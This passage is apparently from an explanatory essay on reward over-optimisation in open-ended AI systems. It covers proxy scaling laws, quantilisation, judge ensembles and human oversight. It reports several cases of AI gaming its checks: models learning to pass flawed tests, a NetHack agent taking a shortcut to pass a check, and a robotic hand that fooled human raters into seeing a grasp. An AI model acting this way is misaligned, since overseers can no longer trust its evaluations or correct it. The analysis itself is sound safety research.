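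Those experiments used GPT-3-family models, which are now several generations old, but later work has found similar behaviour elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation therefore does not require an explicit score. In the programming experiments of 2026, the share of flawed tests passed rose to 0.86, while the share of complete tests passed peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

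Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of human judgement behind the proxy. If M is the number of comparisons used to train it and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M candidates, and nothing in the data distinguishes any other candidate from the average. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log 2M), so no method of training the proxy can do better.

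The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, but a plain log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Over that range, √log M rises from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data increases the gain by roughly 40%. In best-of-n selection, K is about log n − 1, so the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to M. A measure learned from a fixed set of human judgements can therefore guide only a limited search, but an open-ended system is meant to keep searching.

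Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact best policy for a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They give conditions under which such an agent produces catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network just falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to suit that function. A distance formula of the kind used in novelty search contains very few bits about human values, so it would presumably not meet this requirement.

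Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and gives valuable results. This matches the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve, but the peak is hard to find in an open-ended system. Gao and colleagues could plot true reward because they had a gold model. A system that invents mathematics has no such model, and its own scores keep rising both before and after the peak.

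### Measures that move

The third premise may look weakest for the measures in this field, because most of them change as the system works. Once the robot has learned how a latch works or visited a corner, novelty and progress give it no reward for doing the same thing again, whereas a fixed score could keep rewarding it forever.

Measures that don't reward the same trick twice may still reward an endless series of similar tricks. Suppose a robot needs an hour to work out a new latch, which yields 60 bits of information, and ten seconds to inspect a new block, which yields 10 bits. Inspecting blocks yields 3,600 bits an hour, even though no block is rewarded twice. The problem eases if each new trick takes more effort or brings less reward than the last. Rewards for reaching novel stopping places shrink as those places fill a closed room, but not in open country. Compression progress stops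 rewarding new scratches but can still reward new encryption keys.

The measure has to treat all members of a family as the same thing to stop rewarding the whole family. A judge could learn to mark down scratched blocks, for example, but the robot could then move on to dents and stains. Each correction helps, and new families may eventually become hard to invent. But no argument in the literature shows that this happens before the system has wasted most of its effort.

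It also matters whether a measure changes towards what people value. The archive and the learner change because of what the system has done, so they add no information about what people value. If a measure could not distinguish scratches from discoveries at the start, adding more scratches to the archive will not fix it. Fixing it takes outside evidence, such as a person's verdict or the result of a game.

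Developers may sometimes get such evidence early enough to step in. Beigi and colleagues regularly asked their models whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The answers predicted later cheating while visible cheating was still rare. However, the researchers also had a complete set of tests to confirm what was happening.

### Is there anything to game without a target?

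Advocates of novelty search sometimes suggest that a search with no objective has nothing to exploit, which is partly true. Novelty search does not push every candidate towards the same score, so one successful trick need not take over. In MAP-Elites, a candidate that exploits the measure occupies only its own cell, and the rest of the grid may still be useful.

Even a search without a target selects for something, and programs can achieve it in unwanted ways. In Tierra, an early artificial world that Ecoffet and colleagues describe, programs had no task beyond copying themselves in a shared memory. Parasites evolved, and then parasites that preyed on them. This wasn't cheating, because Tierra's purpose was to see what would evolve, but it would be a serious failure in a system meant to produce useful software. Only purely random selection leaves an optimiser nothing to exploit, but it is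 little help with hard problems.

Ecoffet and colleagues add a third level, the incentives of the agents that a search produces. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people use birth control and care about art and justice. They argue that most of what people value comes from having escaped evolution's incentives, so a gap between a search and its products can be desirable. The example supports the claim that such gaps aren't always bad, but it gives much less reason to be confident that a new one will be good, because human values are a single favourable case, judged by the people who hold them.

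### Filtering instead of maximising

A designer who cannot perfect the measure can limit how strongly the system optimises for it. One way is to use the measure as a filter that accepts every candidate above a threshold and gives no extra credit for scoring higher. The minimal criterion in novelty search works like this, and Hughes and colleagues describe their learnability requirement as a generalisation of it.

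Suppose again that a judge wrongly gives top marks to one worthless item in 10,000. A search that generates a million candidates will produce about a hundred of these mistakes. If it keeps only the hundred highest-scoring candidates, it may keep only mistakes. If it instead keeps the best-scoring 1%, the mistakes will make up only about a hundred of the 10,000 candidates it keeps.

The filter is imprecise because it cannot pick out the best of what it accepts. A high threshold also discards stepping stones, while a low one lets through a lot of dull material. The filter gives protection only when the generator is not being trained to pass it. The NetHack agent was trained by reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail check, and it learned the shortcut of eating hallucinogenic mould to pass it.

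Quantilisation turns the filter into a rule with a guarantee. Skalse and colleagues list quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, among the alternatives to maximising a reward. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of behaviour that people already trust, such as imitation of human researchers. It ranks possible actions by the measure, takes the top fraction q of that distribution and picks from it at random. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before:

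P(x) ≤ P₀(x)/q,

where P₀ is the base distribution. With q at 1%, a trick that the base distribution produces once in 10,000 attempts appears at most once in 100, however much the measure overrates it.

The same bound also limits discoveries. An idea that human imitators would have once in a billion attempts appears at most once in ten million. A designer could let the system build on its results by using each round's output as the base for the next, but the guarantee is quickly lost. After one round, the trick can appear up to once in 100 attempts, and after two the bound reaches 1. (This follows from the inequality and is not a published result.) Returning to the original base each time keeps the guarantee but prevents the accumulation that makes a system open-ended.

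### Combining unlike measures

A system could also require each candidate to satisfy several measures that fail in different ways. OMNI, for example, combines learning progress with a language model's assessment of interestingness. Static would fail the first measure, and a thousand arbitrary latches would fail the second.

If two judges each gave top marks to one in 10,000 worthless items, and their errors were independent, only one worthless item in a hundred million would get top marks from both. Real judges share training data and therefore make some of the same mistakes, which are exactly what a search optimising against them will select for. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, but according to the title of one of them, this does not eliminate reward hacking. Averaging three image classifiers also helped only partly.

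Each condition a system adds makes it reject more good work. If three measures each accept 80% of worthwhile candidates and make independent errors, only about 51% pass all three. The most original candidates may be the most likely to be rejected, as a judge with professional taste might have rejected some of AlphaGo's moves. Dharna and colleagues recount the most famous of these, Move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but Go players learn to play one only on the third or fourth. According to David Silver of the AlphaGo team, players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake.

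### Refreshing the judge

Instead of adding judges, the designer can keep retraining one on new human verdicts. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If the system covers the distance d in k equal stages and gets a new reward model for each, the total is

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k),

an improvement of bd log k over using one model throughout. Ten stages add about 2.3bd. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. It also leaves regressional failure untouched, since that affects a.

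The experiments on flawed tests cast doubt on the assumption that a and b are constant. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model to the complete tests, visible cheating fell, but the model could still describe how to cheat. Cheating came back quickly once they restored the flawed tests. If a new judge has any remaining weakness, the optimiser may therefore have already learned to look for weaknesses.

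Every refresh requires new human judgements that cover whatever the system has started to produce. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, stress that a check made today may not hold for later artefacts, because an open-ended system keeps producing things its observers could not predict. They suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. This might help with speed, but an overseer trained without human input is another proxy. Retraining can also narrow the search, as happened when the classifier that had learned to reject fooling images rejected most of Picbreeder's good pictures too.

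### Keeping people in the selection

People could make the choices themselves, as they did on Picbreeder. Much of the first premise would then no longer apply, because the selection would use human judgement directly. But this is slow, and automated searches can need more trials than people could judge one by one. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch took around a million iterations to discover a new method for packing bins.

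Ecoffet and colleagues accept that human selection can be too expensive, and suggest finding out which kinds of human input help most. In early experiments, combining human choices with novelty search made the search more efficient, so a few well-placed decisions may help a lot. They also propose training a model on people's preferences to guide the rest of the search, but that model would again be a proxy, with the limits that Gao and Aouad measured.

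People can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Sheth and colleagues worry that people who see a stream of machine-made results could gradually adapt their preferences to it. They would then agree with the system more even though it had not improved. Showing some of the results to people who had not seen earlier ones might reveal this drift, though neither paper tests this.

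### What safety costs in discovery

All these methods limit how far or how fast the system can move from what people already understand. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, researchers follow their own interests and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The centrally directed society would probably make much less progress, but the open one might also discover new weapons. They do not know how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk, and offer few confident recommendations.

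People can sometimes shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards, as breeders did when they produced tame foxes in 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw, a system of autonomous agents that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Capability grew faster than security in this case, but one case doesn't show that the three goals must always conflict. A system that wastes most of its effort on trivial details such as scratches could become both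 safer and more inventive with a better judge. The trade-off is more plausible for systems that already use their judges as well as they can.

The paper's practical advice depends less on the triangle. Sheth and colleagues propose budgets for novelty or complexity, which limit how much each artefact may differ from the last. They also propose searches that stay close to behaviour known to be safe. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery, where a mistake can be irreversible. A novelty budget gives reviewers time to keep up, but it would also rule out a sudden jump like Move 37.

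Nobody has measured this trade-off well. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a test based on a MAP-Elites search, in which the algorithm gets one list of cells to fill with good candidates and another for which it must never find one. A simpler version asks novelty search to find as many new behaviours as possible for a robot without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Counting the behaviours lost at each level of safety would show how steep the trade-off is for a given measure. Ecoffet and colleagues only proposed these tests in their 2020 paper, and Sheth and colleagues were still calling for such benchmarks in a later paper.
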